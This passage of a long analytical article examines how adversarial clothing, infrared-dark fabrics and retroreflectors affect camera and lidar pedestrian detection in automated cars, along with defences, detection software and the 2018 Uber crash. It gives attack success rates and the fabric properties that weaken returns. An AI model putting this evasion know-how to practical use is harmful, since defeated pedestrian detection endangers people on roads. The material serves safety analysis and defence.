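Unfamiliar detectors reduced the success of MotionPatch in a revealing way. A pattern designed on YOLOv5 succeeded 79.3% of the time against YOLOv8 and 80.9% against the much newer YOLO26. Against RT-DETR, whose design differs more, the rate was 36.5%. Against four models that find objects from a written description such as "person", it was between 19 and 40%. A detector's similarity to the one used for the design seems to matter more than its age. (The paper prints identical figures for Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR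 whether or not the designers knew those models. This is probably an error, so those figures deserve little weight.)

The evidence on distance is less clear. In simulation, MotionPatch succeeded close to 100% of the time at 25 m, which seems to contradict the decline that *AdvTiles* found. But detectors often miss small, distant figures whatever they wear. At 25 m, MotionPatch was compared with other adversarial patterns, not with ordinary clothes, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the effect came from the pattern.

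In the real trial, YOLOv5s, a small version of YOLOv5, detected a pedestrian wearing the printed pattern in 7.5% of video frames by day and 25.4% in very dim light. Suppose the daytime rate held for a car whose detector runs ten times a second and whose tracker needs three detections. If detections fell at random, the third would arrive after about four seconds on average. A car at 40 mph covers 40 m in 2.2 seconds, so one relying on that small detector alone would probably hit a person 40 m ahead. The trial involved no car, and the paper's main text does not give the pedestrian's distance from the camera.

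### What counts as a success

Most studies consider an attack successful if none of the detector's boxes overlaps the person enough to count as a correct detection. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, argue that this overstates the danger. If the detector draws a box around only the upper half of a pedestrian, the attack may count as a success even though the car would still have a reason to brake.

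They propose a stricter test, in which an attack on a person succeeds only if no detection box touches that person at all. But they score whole images, and count an image as a success if even one person in it goes undetected. The stricter test lowers the success rate and scoring by image raises it, so their rates are not always lower than the usual ones.

By this measure, T-SEA patches designed on YOLOv5 succeeded in 45% of images across seven sets of driving data, and the researchers' own patches succeeded in 52%. Cao and colleagues also explain that results from ordinary photographs can mislead because pedestrians fill much less of the image in high-resolution driving data, where patches designed on smaller photographs tend to work poorly.

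Two of these researchers are affiliated with a laboratory of the Chinese carmaker Changan, but the 11 detectors in the study are all public research models, as are those in the other studies. Many are old, including Faster R-CNN (2015), SSD (2016) and YOLOv3 (2018). A carmaker's detector has private training data and different cameras, and it may combine several frames or sensors. The results on unfamiliar models are therefore more relevant, and they range from under 20% to over 90%.

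There is little reason to assume that production systems are immune. In the IIHS tests, two cars failed to slow for a dummy wearing reflective strips, which were not designed to defeat detection. A car's owner could also test many patterns on it without knowing how its software works. A fair trial could follow the plan of the costume test suggested earlier, with a dummy in adversarial, randomly patterned and plain clothes 10 to 40 m from a production car.

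### Defences for camera detectors

Developers can defend a detector by training it on deliberately altered images (adversarial training), by finding suspicious areas in each image and smoothing or erasing them, or by limiting unusually strong responses inside the network. Zhang and colleagues tested nine defences against printed shirts and trousers, using Faster R-CNN as the detector. Two people turned in a circle in front of the camera, mostly 4 m away. The percentages are consistent with a test of 128 images.

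The table gives the success rates of two outfits. The designers computed one outfit's pattern using only the undefended detector, and the other's using three versions of the detector together: one undefended, one with adversarial training, and one with a limit on strong responses.

| Defence | Outfit designed on the undefended detector | Outfit designed on three versions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 96.1% | 96.1% |
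| Adversarial training | 5.5% | 64.8% |
| Limiting strong responses (FNC) | 95.3% | 98.4% |
| Filtering areas with unusually dense detail (IDBD) | 25.0% | 69.5% |
| Smoothing sharp colour changes (LGS) | 28.1% | 82.8% |
| Finding patches with a second network (NAPGuard) | 96.1% | 96.1% |

Adversarial training worked very well against outfits whose designers had not expected it, but an outfit designed to defeat it succeeded 76.6% of the time. The outfit in the last column defeated all nine defences in most images, including the seven that its designers had not used. Seen from the front, it succeeded more than 80% of the time against every defence.

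Defences can also make a detector worse at finding people who aren't trying to hide. One called SAC, which finds and removes suspected patches, cut average precision on people wearing harmless random patterns from 88.5 to 48.5 in simulation. A car using SAC might therefore miss someone who happened to be wearing a boldly patterned shirt. Adversarial training didn't cause a similar drop in this test, but Zhang and colleagues suggest that it makes the detector worse at finding small figures, which for a car means distant pedestrians.

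Defences appear to work much better against patches that cover only part of the body. Zheng and colleagues compared 11 defences on 94,000 images with 94 kinds of patch. Without a defence, the detectors' average precision for people was 30.7. The best three defences, NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard, raised it to about 76. But NAPGuard made no difference in the clothing test, probably because it learned to find a patch as a distinct area within the image, and a whole outfit has no such area.

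Some of the defenses are too slow for a moving car. PAD took about 30 seconds per image, during which a car at 40 mph would travel more than 500 m. It was also less reliable on real photographs, where it sometimes mistook people for patches and erased them. NutNet took tens of milliseconds, which might be fast enough, although a detector running ten times a second has only 100 milliseconds per run for all its processing.

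Zheng and colleagues retrained three defences on their own collection, which has a wider range of patches, and raised average precision by 15 points overall. The gains extended to a T-shirt pattern left out of the training images, on which NAPGuard's score rose from 50.2 to 70.9. That makes broad retraining one of the more promising options, but it needs a continuing supply of new patterns, and designers who know the defence can still adapt to it.

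Certified defences avoid this race because they come with a proof that no patch within stated limits can succeed. The proof applies only if the patches are no larger or more numerous than the developers assumed, and a full outfit could easily exceed those limits. Zheng and colleagues tested two certified defences, and both performed worse than the best ordinary ones. Against a single patch on YOLOv3, the certified defences reached an average precision of about 69, compared with 87 for NutNet.

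Another option is to add a sensor that does not depend on visible colour, such as a thermal camera. It records heat, so ordinary ink should affect it little, but designers can choose materials that also change the thermal image. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes clothes designed to work against both kinds of camera. When five volunteers wore them in groups of two to four, the clothes evaded several detectors that combine visible and thermal data. Lidar is harder to fool with a print because it measures the distance to the cloth, which does not depend on the printed colours.

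## What a lidar measures from a clothed person

Most clothing that confuses cameras has little effect on lidar data. Cloth that absorbs infrared light causes more problems, as do reflective strips that send back far too much of it.

### Distance from the time of an echo

If a return arrives a time *t* after the pulse left, the distance is *R* = *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light and the 2 accounts for the trip to the person and back. A timing error of a billionth of a second moves a point by 15 cm, because light covers 30 cm in that time. Makers of automotive lidars typically advertise a precision of about 3 cm, which is enough to separate an arm from the torso behind it.

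Colour does not appear in this formula. The lidar records points on the surface of whatever the person is wearing, whether that is a shirt with an adversarial pattern or a dinosaur suit. Darkness is not a problem either, and night is if anything slightly easier because sunlight adds noise.

### Reflectance and range

A lidar records a point only if the return is strong enough to stand out from the noise. In clear air, for a surface that fills the laser beam and scatters light evenly, the received power is

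*P* = *P*₀ · *η* · *A* · *ρ* cos *θ* / (π*R*²)

- *P*₀ is the power of the outgoing pulse.
- *η* is the efficiency of the lidar's optics and sensor.
- *A* is the area of the receiving lens.
- *ρ* is the reflectance of the surface at the laser's wavelength.
- *θ* is the angle at which the beam hits the surface, with 0 meaning head-on.
- *R* is the distance.

The whole pulse lands on the cloth at any distance, but the cloth scatters it in all directions, so the share that reaches the lens falls with the square of the distance. The lens therefore receives a quarter as much power from a coat at 80 m as from the same coat at 40 m.

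Haran and Chien (2016), in *Infrared Reflectivity of Pedestrian Mannequin for Autonomous Emergency Braking Testing*, give a version of the equation for returned power with *R*⁴ instead of *R*². This is correct for a target of fixed size that is smaller than the beam, which also catches less of the pulse as the beam spreads. A beam that widens by 0.1 degrees is 7 cm across at 40 m and 17 cm at 100 m. A torso fills the beam at both distances, but a wrist or a walking stick does not.

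The maximum range is the distance at which *P* drops to the weakest power the lidar can detect. For a surface that fills the beam, this range is proportional to the square root of reflectance. Cutting reflectance from 80% to 10% therefore reduces the range to √(10/80), or about 35%, of its original value. A lidar that reaches 200 m with the brighter surface would reach about 71 m with the darker one.

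### Points on a person

A lidar sends out its pulses in a grid of directions, so the points land further apart at longer distances. If the pulses are 0.1 degrees apart horizontally and 0.2 degrees apart vertically, the spacing at 40 m is 7 cm by 14 cm. A person 0.5 m wide and 1.7 m tall then gets about 7 columns of 12 points. For a width *w*, a height *h* and angular spacings *α* and *β* in radians, the number of points is roughly

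*N* ≈ *wh* / (*R*²*αβ*)

The table also includes a flat target 15 cm wide and 80 cm tall. According to SPIE's *Toward standard tests for automotive lidar systems*, testers used this size to represent a small child. (SPIE is an international society for optics.)

| Distance | Points on the adult | Points on the child-sized target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 m | about 350 | about 50 |
| 40 m | about 85 | about 12 |
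| 60 m | about 40 | about 5 |
| 100 m | about 14 | about 2 |

Real people return somewhat fewer points because they don't fill a rectangle. With the reaction time and braking assumed in the 40 mph example, a car needs 100 m to stop from about 76 mph. So on a motorway, the software might have to react to an adult from about 14 points per sweep.

### Black clothes that are bright in infrared

Most automotive lidars use infrared light, often at 905 or 1,550 nm. People see wavelengths only up to about 700 nm, and textile makers choose dyes for their visible color. Haran (2008), in *Short-Wave Infrared Diffuse Reflectance of Textile Materials*, measured 96 cotton and polyester fabrics and found that their reflectance in visible light averaged about 20% and varied widely.

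Most of the fabrics reflected 50 to 70% of light between 900 and 1,700 nm, a range that includes both lidar wavelengths. A black cotton T-shirt fabric and a black polyester reflected less than 5% of visible light but about 70% of infrared. Most dyes are nearly transparent at these infrared wavelengths, so reflectance depends mainly on the fibre. Cotton absorbs slightly more light near 1,492 nm, and polyester near 1,656 nm.

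Haran and Chien later published figures for individual fabrics. The table shows a selection, averaged over 800 to 1,100 nm.

| Fabric | Infrared reflectance |
| --- | --- |
| White polyester poplin | 72% |
| Black polyester poplin | 69% |
| Black cotton T-shirt knit | 67% |
| Polyester print, colour "Flax" | 72% |
| Patterned polyester, colour "Flax" | 27% |
| Blue camouflage cotton | 19% |
| Two black cotton prints | 4% each |

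Black and white poplin differ by only 3 points, which changes the maximum range by about 2%. By the square-root rule, a lidar could detect the black T-shirt fabric about four times as far away as the two black prints.

The patterned "Flax" polyester may be the reverse, a pale cloth that is fairly dark in infrared. The evidence is thin, because Haran and Chien list no visible reflectance for it and only its name suggests that it looks pale.

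Haran attributes the low readings to gaps in the weave, which let light through. Gaps could explain a reading of 27%, although on a person some of the light that passed through would come back from the layer underneath or from skin, which reflects 40 to 60%. Gaps can hardly explain a reading of 4%, because if the solid parts of the cloth reflected 70% of the light, the gaps would have to cover about 94% of the cloth. A pigment that absorbs infrared, such as carbon black, seems a more likely cause.

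An adversarial pattern printed on clothing with ordinary dyes would largely disappear at the laser's wavelength. A pattern printed with an infrared-absorbing pigment would still weaken some returns, and at long range it could leave holes in the point cloud, but the remaining points would be at the right distance.

Infrared-dark clothing seems to be uncommon, since only three of the listed fabrics reflected less than 15%. But the samples were all cotton or polyester, and Haran recommended also measuring wool, nylon and blends. Haran and Chien proposed that test dummies wear fabric reflecting 46 to 70%. This range represents ordinary clothes well, but a car could pass every test with such a dummy and still have trouble with an infrared-dark coat.

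### The Bradford and Valeo study

In *Analysis of Automotive Lidar Corner Cases Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2025), Alavi, Illing and colleagues from the University of Bradford and Valeo, which makes lidars for cars, simulated how much dark surfaces affect lidar on the road. They studied cars instead of pedestrians. The white car had 80% reflectance and the black car had 4%, the same as the two black cotton prints.

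The team built the scenes in the CARLA simulator. They then calculated the strength of each return using the lidar equation, with an extra term for light lost in the air. They added noise from the weather and discarded points that were too weak to detect.

With a simulated Velodyne HDL-64E, an older spinning lidar, the maximum range was 240 m for the white car and about 60 m for the black one, close to the 54 m that the square-root rule gives. Under the braking assumptions above, a car travelling at about 57 mph can stop within 60 m. In city traffic and clear air, infrared-black clothing should therefore rarely keep such a lidar from detecting a pedestrian in time for the car to stop, but it could on a fast road. A pedestrian would also produce far fewer points than a car at the same distance.

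Bad weather affected the black car sooner. In another experiment, the team placed each car 23 m from a simulated Valeo lidar. The black car produced no points at all once fog reduced visibility below 140 m, although a human driver could still see a car at 23 m in such fog. In snow, the lidar lost the black car at 10 mm of precipitation an hour and the white one at 28 mm. Rain made little difference. (The simulation also included dust, which weakens the signal by a related process.)

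At longer distances, the detection software sometimes missed the white car even though the lidar was still receiving points from it.

The team also calculated the highest speed at which a car could stop before hitting a stationary black car in fog with 50 m visibility. They reported 66 km/h on a dry road and 33 km/h on a wet one, assuming decelerations of 10 and 5 m/s². The wet figure looks too low, because halving the deceleration should divide the safe speed by √2 for the same detection distance, which gives about 47 km/h.

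The researchers conclude that in bad weather a car could often slow down, whereas current systems switch off the driving assistant. Their conclusion seems reasonable, although two of them work for a company that sells lidars. They compared their simulation method with real experiments, but note that other lidars would give different results.

Real driving data also show that dark objects can cause problems for cameras and lidar at the same time. In *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis*, Zendel, Huemer and colleagues searched about 41,000 daytime frames published by Audi and confirmed 94 in which objects were too dark for the camera. The lidar data had missing or false points in 52 of these frames, and the problems were severe in 14. Most of the dark objects were moving cars, and movement also distorts a point cloud, so darkness may not explain the lidar problems in all 52 frames.

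Lidar did much better where the camera image was overexposed. Only 228 of 2,690 such frames had a lidar problem, although many of the others were overexposed only in the sky, where a lidar has nothing to measure.

### Reflective strips and glare

A retroreflector, such as the strip on a safety vest, sends most of the light back in a narrow cone instead of scattering it. If that cone extends 1 degree from the beam in every direction, the return is about 3,000 times as strong as from ordinary cloth that reflects the same share of the light.

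This makes the strips themselves easy for a lidar to detect. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) describes a farm robot that recognises a high-visibility vest if at least one lidar point on a person is bright enough. The robot needs at most 1.4 m to stop, so it can wait until the person is close. By contrast, two of the camera-based cars in the IIHS test did not slow for strips.

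A very strong return can still corrupt the data around it. Gump, Henley and colleagues (2026), in *Ghosts in the Point Clouds*, explain how this happens in lidars that have many pixels behind a shared lens:

1. Some of the light bounces or scatters between the lens and the sensor and lands on pixels that face other parts of the scene.
2. The detour takes almost no extra time, so those pixels record false points at the same distance as the retroreflector.
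3. If the stray light is stronger than the true return at a pixel, software that keeps only the strongest echo discards the real object.

If a strip's return is 3,000 times as strong as that of typical cloth, and one part in 10,000 of it leaks into a nearby pixel, the stray light there is 0.3 times as strong as a return from typical cloth at that distance. A person in that pixel wearing ordinary clothes would still stand out. A person wearing cloth with 4% reflectance would return only about 0.07 times as much light as typical cloth, so the glare would be more than four times as strong as the real signal.

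Glare is less likely to hide the person wearing the strips than someone in dark clothing beside a stop sign or a road worker. The false points around the wearer are at the wearer's own distance, so the car still has a reason to brake. Glare can also cause unnecessary braking, for instance if an overhead sign produces a phantom wall across a motorway.

Older spinning lidars largely avoided glare. The HDL-64E had two groups of detectors with separate optics, and only one detector in each group was active at a time. Newer designs without spinning parts are smaller and cheaper but more prone to glare. Gump and colleagues point out that widely used driving datasets were recorded with older designs and contain little glare, so a model trained on them has few examples to learn from.

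Many newer lidars count individual photons, which causes another error, called pileup. After detecting a photon, a pixel cannot detect another for a short time, about 11 billionths of a second in the commercial lidar that *VisionSIM* (2026) describes. When a retroreflector floods the pixel with light, the earliest photons block the later ones, so the lidar measures too short a distance and too weak a return. Zhu and Shen (2026) add in *Learning to Suppress SPAD-based LiDAR Flare* that excessive light can make objects look larger than they are.

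False points can also come from reflections outside the lidar. *Ghost-FWL* (2026) describes "ghosts" that appear when pulses bounce off glass or other reflective surfaces on their way to or from an object. Removing glare inside the sensor would not get rid of these.

### Open tests beside reflective signs

Carmakers usually keep their lidar comparisons private, but SPIE's *Can you see me?* describes a public test held in Florida in April 2022. According to the paper, lidars with similar advertised specifications often perform quite differently in the field. The researchers published results for eight automotive lidars with advertised ranges of 100 to 200 m. They placed child-sized targets with 10% reflectance 5 to 200 m away, first alone and then next to traffic cones, barriers and signs with retroreflective surfaces.

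A target counted as detected if it produced at least 20 points over 100 frames. The table shows the furthest target that each lidar detected.

| Lidar | Targets alone | Beside retroreflectors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B | 120 m | 120 m, but missed those at 80 and 100 m |
| H | 90 m | 45 m |
| C and F | 50 m | 45 m |
| D | 40 m | 30 m |
| E | 40 m | 25 m |
| A | 30 m | 30 m |
| G | 25 m | 25 m |

Retroreflectors also reduced the number of points on the targets by 24% on average. A second round, with nine models, again showed that bright signs made nearby dark targets harder to detect. Two possible causes, which the test did not separate, are glare inside the sensor and reduced laser power. Some lidars may turn down their laser power when they receive a very strong return, which would weaken every other return.

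Even without retroreflectors, most of the lidars fell far short of their advertised range. A car that relied only on a lidar with a range of 25 m could not stop in time for the target if it were going faster than about 35 mph. This was a hard test, though, because a child in typical clothes would return nearly six times as much light as the target. The small number of points also limited the results, and a taller child would produce more.

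### Removing the glare

Gump and colleagues remove glare before the lidar turns its echoes into a point cloud. They first measured how light spreads inside their lidar by shining an infrared torch at it from 49 positions. Their software then keeps up to three echoes per pixel, corrects them for pileup and predicts how much stray light each pixel should receive:

*g*(*u*) = Σ *a*(*u*, *u*′) · *y*(*u*′)

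Here *y*(*u*′) is the strength of an echo that reaches another pixel, *u*′, at about the same time, and *a*(*u*, *u*′) is the share of it that leaks into pixel *u*. The sum of these leaks over all other pixels is the expected glare, *g*(*u*). If an echo contains more photons than *g*(*u*), the software calculates the probability that glare alone would produce that many. The lower this probability, the stronger the evidence that the echo came from a real surface.

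The researchers tested this method on a commercial lidar with a stop sign, a number plate, traffic cones, a traffic drum and a high-visibility vest. In one scene, they placed a black mannequin, representing a child crossing the road, at the same distance as a stop sign and a drum, so that the glare arrived at the same time as the mannequin's return. The method recovered the mannequin and preserved a person wearing the vest. An earlier method based on a neural network had trouble with complicated shapes such as cones and vests, and some other methods remove so much of the signal that they can delete a person along with the glare.

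Gump and colleagues have not yet tested their method in outdoor traffic, where sunlight adds noise. Each sensor also needs its own calibration, and scratches, dust or condensation on the lens may make that calibration less accurate.

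## How software turns lidar points into a pedestrian

A car can hit a pedestrian even after its lidar has recorded dozens of points on that person, because the points come without labels. Software has to separate them from the road, group those that belong to the same object, identify the object and track it from scan to scan. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman whom its lidar had first detected more than five seconds before the impact.

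### From points to objects

Many systems begin by removing the ground, which would otherwise connect every object to its neighbours. Patchwork++, a widely used method that Sykora, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *TriO*, build on, divides the surroundings into patches and fits a flat plane to each, so that it can follow slopes. The height of a point above its patch is

*e* = **n** · (**p** − **c**)

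Here **p** is the position of the point, **c** is the centre of the patch, and **n** is an arrow of length 1 at right angles to the plane. Points with a small *e* count as road. A standing person in a costume is far above any sensible cut-off, but someone lying in the road, or a long train of cloth, may be partly counted as road. In scenes with unexpected objects on the road, such as a chair or a ball, Patchwork++ marked only 62.8% of the objects' points as obstacles.

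The simplest way to group the remaining points is to join those that are close together. With the lidar in the earlier example, the points on a person 100 m away are about 17 cm apart horizontally and 35 cm apart vertically. If the software joins only points up to 30 cm apart, it splits the person into horizontal rows. Raising the limit to 50 cm keeps the person whole but merges them with a parked car 40 cm away. A bulky costume or a carried mattress narrows the gaps to nearby objects, and a few stray points can bridge the remaining distance.

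Most current detectors learn the grouping from labelled examples. Some process the points directly, while others first sort them into a grid of cells. Learned grouping doesn't need a fixed maximum gap between points, but its results depend on the shapes in the training data.

In *Hi-ALPS*, Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari (2025) measured how much six such detectors depend on an object's outline by altering the points on cars, cyclists and pedestrians in recorded street scenes. Moving half of an object's points in random directions, by about 2 cm at most for a person, made hardly any difference. Deleting the outermost half of the points cut average precision to less than half its normal value.

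Pedestrians were the most vulnerable class because they had the fewest points. Even with unaltered data, average precision was 51 to 60 for pedestrians and 80 to 86 for cars. An inflatable costume also changes the outline, but it adds a continuous surface instead of deleting points. The experiment therefore suggests a weakness but doesn't measure how often a costume would cause a detection error.

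The number of lidar points on an object can affect detection more than stray points around it. *Beyond the Snowflakes* (Yang and Bos, 2026) found that lidar detection improved as snowfall became heavier in two winter driving datasets. The falling flakes added harmful noise, but objects in the snowier scenes happened to have many more points, which outweighed the noise.

### Naming and following the object

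A detector can choose only from the classes its developers gave it. It should still label a person in a dinosaur suit "pedestrian", but the points may look more like a small vehicle or a bush. *LOC* (2025) notes that models trained on a fixed set of classes are often overconfident about objects outside it, so the detector may give the wrong class a high confidence score, which would hide the mistake.

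Lidar detectors are also more likely to make errors on pedestrians who are standing, sitting or lying down than on those who are moving, according to *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024). A person standing at the kerb in a floor-length robe could therefore be harder to classify than the same person walking, although nobody seems to have tested this.

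The tracker then estimates speed from the positions of successive boxes. If stray points stretch a box to one side, its centre moves even though the person has not. A shift of 20 cm between scans a tenth of a second apart looks like a speed of 2 m/s, faster than most people walk. Trackers smooth out such jumps, but smoothing also delays the response when someone steps off the kerb.

### Random points and missing objects in Apollo

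In early 2018, software-testing researchers found that adding a few irrelevant lidar points could make objects disappear from the output of Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. They used metamorphic testing, a method for programs whose correct output is hard to establish. The tester changes the input in a way that should not matter, then compares the outputs from before and after the change. Apollo used a map to discard lidar points outside the drivable area, so adding points there should never have made an object on the road disappear from the output.

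The researchers randomly selected 1,000 scans from Baidu's recordings for each of three experiments. They added 10, 100 or 1,000 random points outside the drivable area and ran the detection software with and without the added points.

| Added points | Scans in which Apollo reported fewer objects |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 27 of 1,000 (2.7%) |
| 100 | 121 of 1,000 (12.1%) |
| 1,000 | 335 of 1,000 (33.5%) |

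A normal scan had more than 100,000 points, so even the largest addition was 1% or less. In one scan, adding ten points was enough to make the software miss a pedestrian.

These percentages are shares of scans, not of pedestrians. The researchers compared the number of objects without checking which ones were real, so some lost objects may have been false detections, and a new false detection could have hidden a real loss. They also left out the tracker, which might have kept an object that was missed in a single scan. Still, adding the points should have had no effect. Baidu's engineers confirmed the problem nine days after the researchers reported it. The engineers suggested adding similar examples to the training data.

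Pham, Yang and Yang (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection*, later tested Apollo 5.5 and four research detectors on 3,769 street scenes. They made small changes that a working lidar might produce, and also removed 60% of the points on each object to imitate a change in colour from white to black. The table shows how much the number of detected objects changed.

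| Detector | Points shifted by up to 2 cm | One point in 10,000 removed | 60% of each object's points removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo 5.5 | 6.5% | 2.5% | 20.1% |
| PointPillars | 9.6% | 0% | 20.8% |
| PointRCNN | 17.5% | 0.1% | 23.5% |
| Voxel R-CNN (cars only) | 4.9% | 0% | 15.0% |
| TED (cars only) | 0% | 0% | 9.8% |

Apollo was again unusually sensitive to tiny changes. Pham and colleagues explain that Apollo combines the confidence of all the points in a region, so losing one point can push an object below the threshold. The other detectors barely reacted to losing a single point, which suggests that this weakness is specific to certain designs. This test did not add points outside the drivable area, so it is unclear whether Baidu fixed the original fault.

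The small shifts had a larger effect here than in *Hi-ALPS*, perhaps because Pham and colleagues moved points across the whole scene instead of only those on the objects. Their results also support the earlier concern about infrared-dark coats, since every detector missed objects that had lost most of their points. TED, the newest detector, did best, but it detects only cars, which have more points than people do. Retraining on altered data made the detectors more robust.

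### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car, although a human operator sat behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

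| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 s | Vehicle (radar) | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 s | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
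| 1.5 s | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The sensors did their job. When the lidar first registered Herzberg, the car was about 100 m away and travelling at 45 mph. With the reaction time and braking assumed in the 40 mph example, it needed about 39 m to stop, so it could have avoided her if it had started to react as late as two seconds before impact. She was wearing a dark coat, and the video from the forward camera shows her only for about the last two seconds. (The NTSB found that visibility at the site was much better than the video suggests.)

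The changes of class did so much harm because Uber's software discarded the object's past positions each time. Those positions would have shown someone moving steadily across the road. Without them, the software used a default for each class, expecting vehicles and bicycles to follow their lane and treating anything classed as "other" as stationary. It never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, which the NTSB attributes to a design that did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

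*How does a robocar see a pedestrian*, a blog post from the weeks after the crash, listed mistaking the pedestrian for a cyclist riding along the road as one possible error, but described it as large and unlikely. The software made that error 2.5 seconds before impact, after switching several times between "vehicle" and "other".

### Why the car did not brake

When the software recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 m away and could no longer stop. Uber had programmed the software to wait one second in such cases so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. The company worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. At 45 mph, a car travels 20 m during a one-second wait.

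After the wait, the car would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gently. The software also let braking increase by no more than 5 m/s² per second, so reaching the maximum of 7 m/s² would have taken 1.4 seconds, longer than the time remaining. Uber later raised this rate limit to 20 m/s² per second. With the same maximum and no waiting period, the car would have hit Herzberg at roughly 23 mph instead of 39 mph.

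Uber's system also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever it was driving. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, which assumed ideal sensors, its warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact.

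That left the operator as the main protection. She looked down towards her phone about six seconds before the crash and looked up one second before it. She had been looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

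It also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture, which had led the company to assess risks poorly, supervise operators weakly and do too little to keep them from becoming complacent. Two other factors were that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona's transport department provided too little oversight.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its class changes. It also removed the one-second wait and allowed hard braking to make an unavoidable collision less severe. In a simulation using the crash data, the new version classified Herzberg correctly at 88 m and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Uber ran the simulation itself, on a crash its engineers had months to study, so the result is better evidence that this fault could be fixed than that the new software was safe in general.

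### Detecting obstacles without naming them

A car can avoid a solid object without identifying it. Class-free detection therefore looks for anything that sticks up from the road, often by estimating occupancy, the probability that something fills a given point in space. A person in a costume or behind a mattress then counts as an obstacle even if no class fits. *LOC* argues that for self-driving cars, detecting unknown objects matters more than classifying them in detail.

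Occupancy models can learn without human labels because each laser pulse provides the labels itself. If a pulse reflects off something 40 m away, the space along its path up to that point must be empty, and the space just behind that point is presumably full. TriO, from the self-driving developer Waabi, learns this way from lidar and also uses cameras and radar. For any position and moment up to a few seconds ahead, it estimates the probability that something is there, the probability that it is an obstacle rather than road, and its velocity.

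Sykora and colleagues tested TriO on scenes with unexpected objects, recorded with different sensors from those used in training. It detected 71.3% of the obstacle data, with an average precision of 81.6. A version trained on labels from Patchwork++ alone detected 59.5%. These are good results for objects the model had no category for, but TriO still missed more than a quarter of the obstacle data. A car may not need every point on an object to brake for it, so the share of whole objects missed could be lower.

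The team also tried making training labels with software that finds objects from a written description. Even when given the exact names of the objects in the scene, the best of these methods found 59.5%, compared with 79.9% for the team's own labels, which rely on shape and height.

Class-free detection still needs returns from the object, so it offers little protection against things deliberately shaped to evade the sensors.

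### False alarms and unpredictable objects

Treating every solid thing as an obstacle produces more false alarms. In *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation*, Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto (2026) tested a different method on real roads, one that looks for points that do not resemble any known class. When they set the threshold low enough to catch 95% of the points on unknown objects, the software also falsely flagged 34% of ordinary points.

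Average precision was only 15.0, but this was almost three times the best earlier result in their comparison. The model had trained on data from a lidar with half as many beams, which probably made the test harder. *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) combined a search for unknown objects with occupancy prediction. Given one location with an unknown object and one ordinary location, the system ranked the first as more suspicious 65.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

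Looking for anything above the road seems more promising for braking, since the car does not have to decide whether an object is unusual. But fog and dust can also produce points above the road. *First-principles Based 3D Virtual Simulation Testing for Discovering SOTIF Corner Cases* (2024) reports that in simulated fog with visibility below 100 m, Autoware consistently mistook the fog for obstacles. In the same study, Apollo failed to detect a truck when fog points overlapped with the truck's points, and the car crashed into it. Filters can remove many airborne points, but they may also remove points from a person.

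The movement of an unidentified object is also harder to predict. A cardboard box will probably stay where it is, while a person of the same size may step into the road. Someone walking at 1.4 m/s covers 2.8 m in two seconds, most of the width of a traffic lane. If the software assumes that every unidentified object might move into the road, the car will slow down for bins and boxes all along the kerb. Assuming that they are all stationary would repeat Uber's mistake with Herzberg, whom the lidar had registered as "other" for a second before her classification first changed.

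Past movement helps separate these cases, and software can measure it without knowing the object's class. It is less useful for a person who has been standing still, because nothing in their track shows that they are about to walk. Sykora and colleagues call forecasting the movement of rare objects an understudied problem. TriO predicts movement, but their test with unexpected objects measured only whether TriO could find those objects.

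## Whether deliberate attacks change how the whole car drives

An attack that fools a detector often does not change how the car drives, because the tracker or another sensor makes up for the error. But in simulators, T-shirts with adversarial patterns have caused collisions, and shirts that resemble a stop sign have caused needless stops. On a private road, an attack on lidar made an automated vehicle hit a mock car at walking pace. Most attacks on commercial cars have failed, although those tests involved traffic signs, not pedestrians.

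### Missed signs and missed pedestrians

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, filmed printed stop signs with adversarial patterns from earlier studies and measured how often four camera detectors missed the signs at distances of 4 to 45 m. They then removed detections at the same rates in a simulator, where the car had a tracker, a planner from Apollo and a standard controller. One pattern had an attack success rate of 71%, yet the car never ran a stop sign in ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph.

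The 71% is misleading because it is an average over nine distance ranges, and in the five ranges beyond 20 m, the detector did not find ordinary stop signs either. The patterns also tended to fail at the distances that mattered for stopping. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 m to brake, and between 15 and 20 m, YOLOv3 still found one of the altered signs in 90% of frames, often enough for the tracker to keep the sign and for the car to stop.

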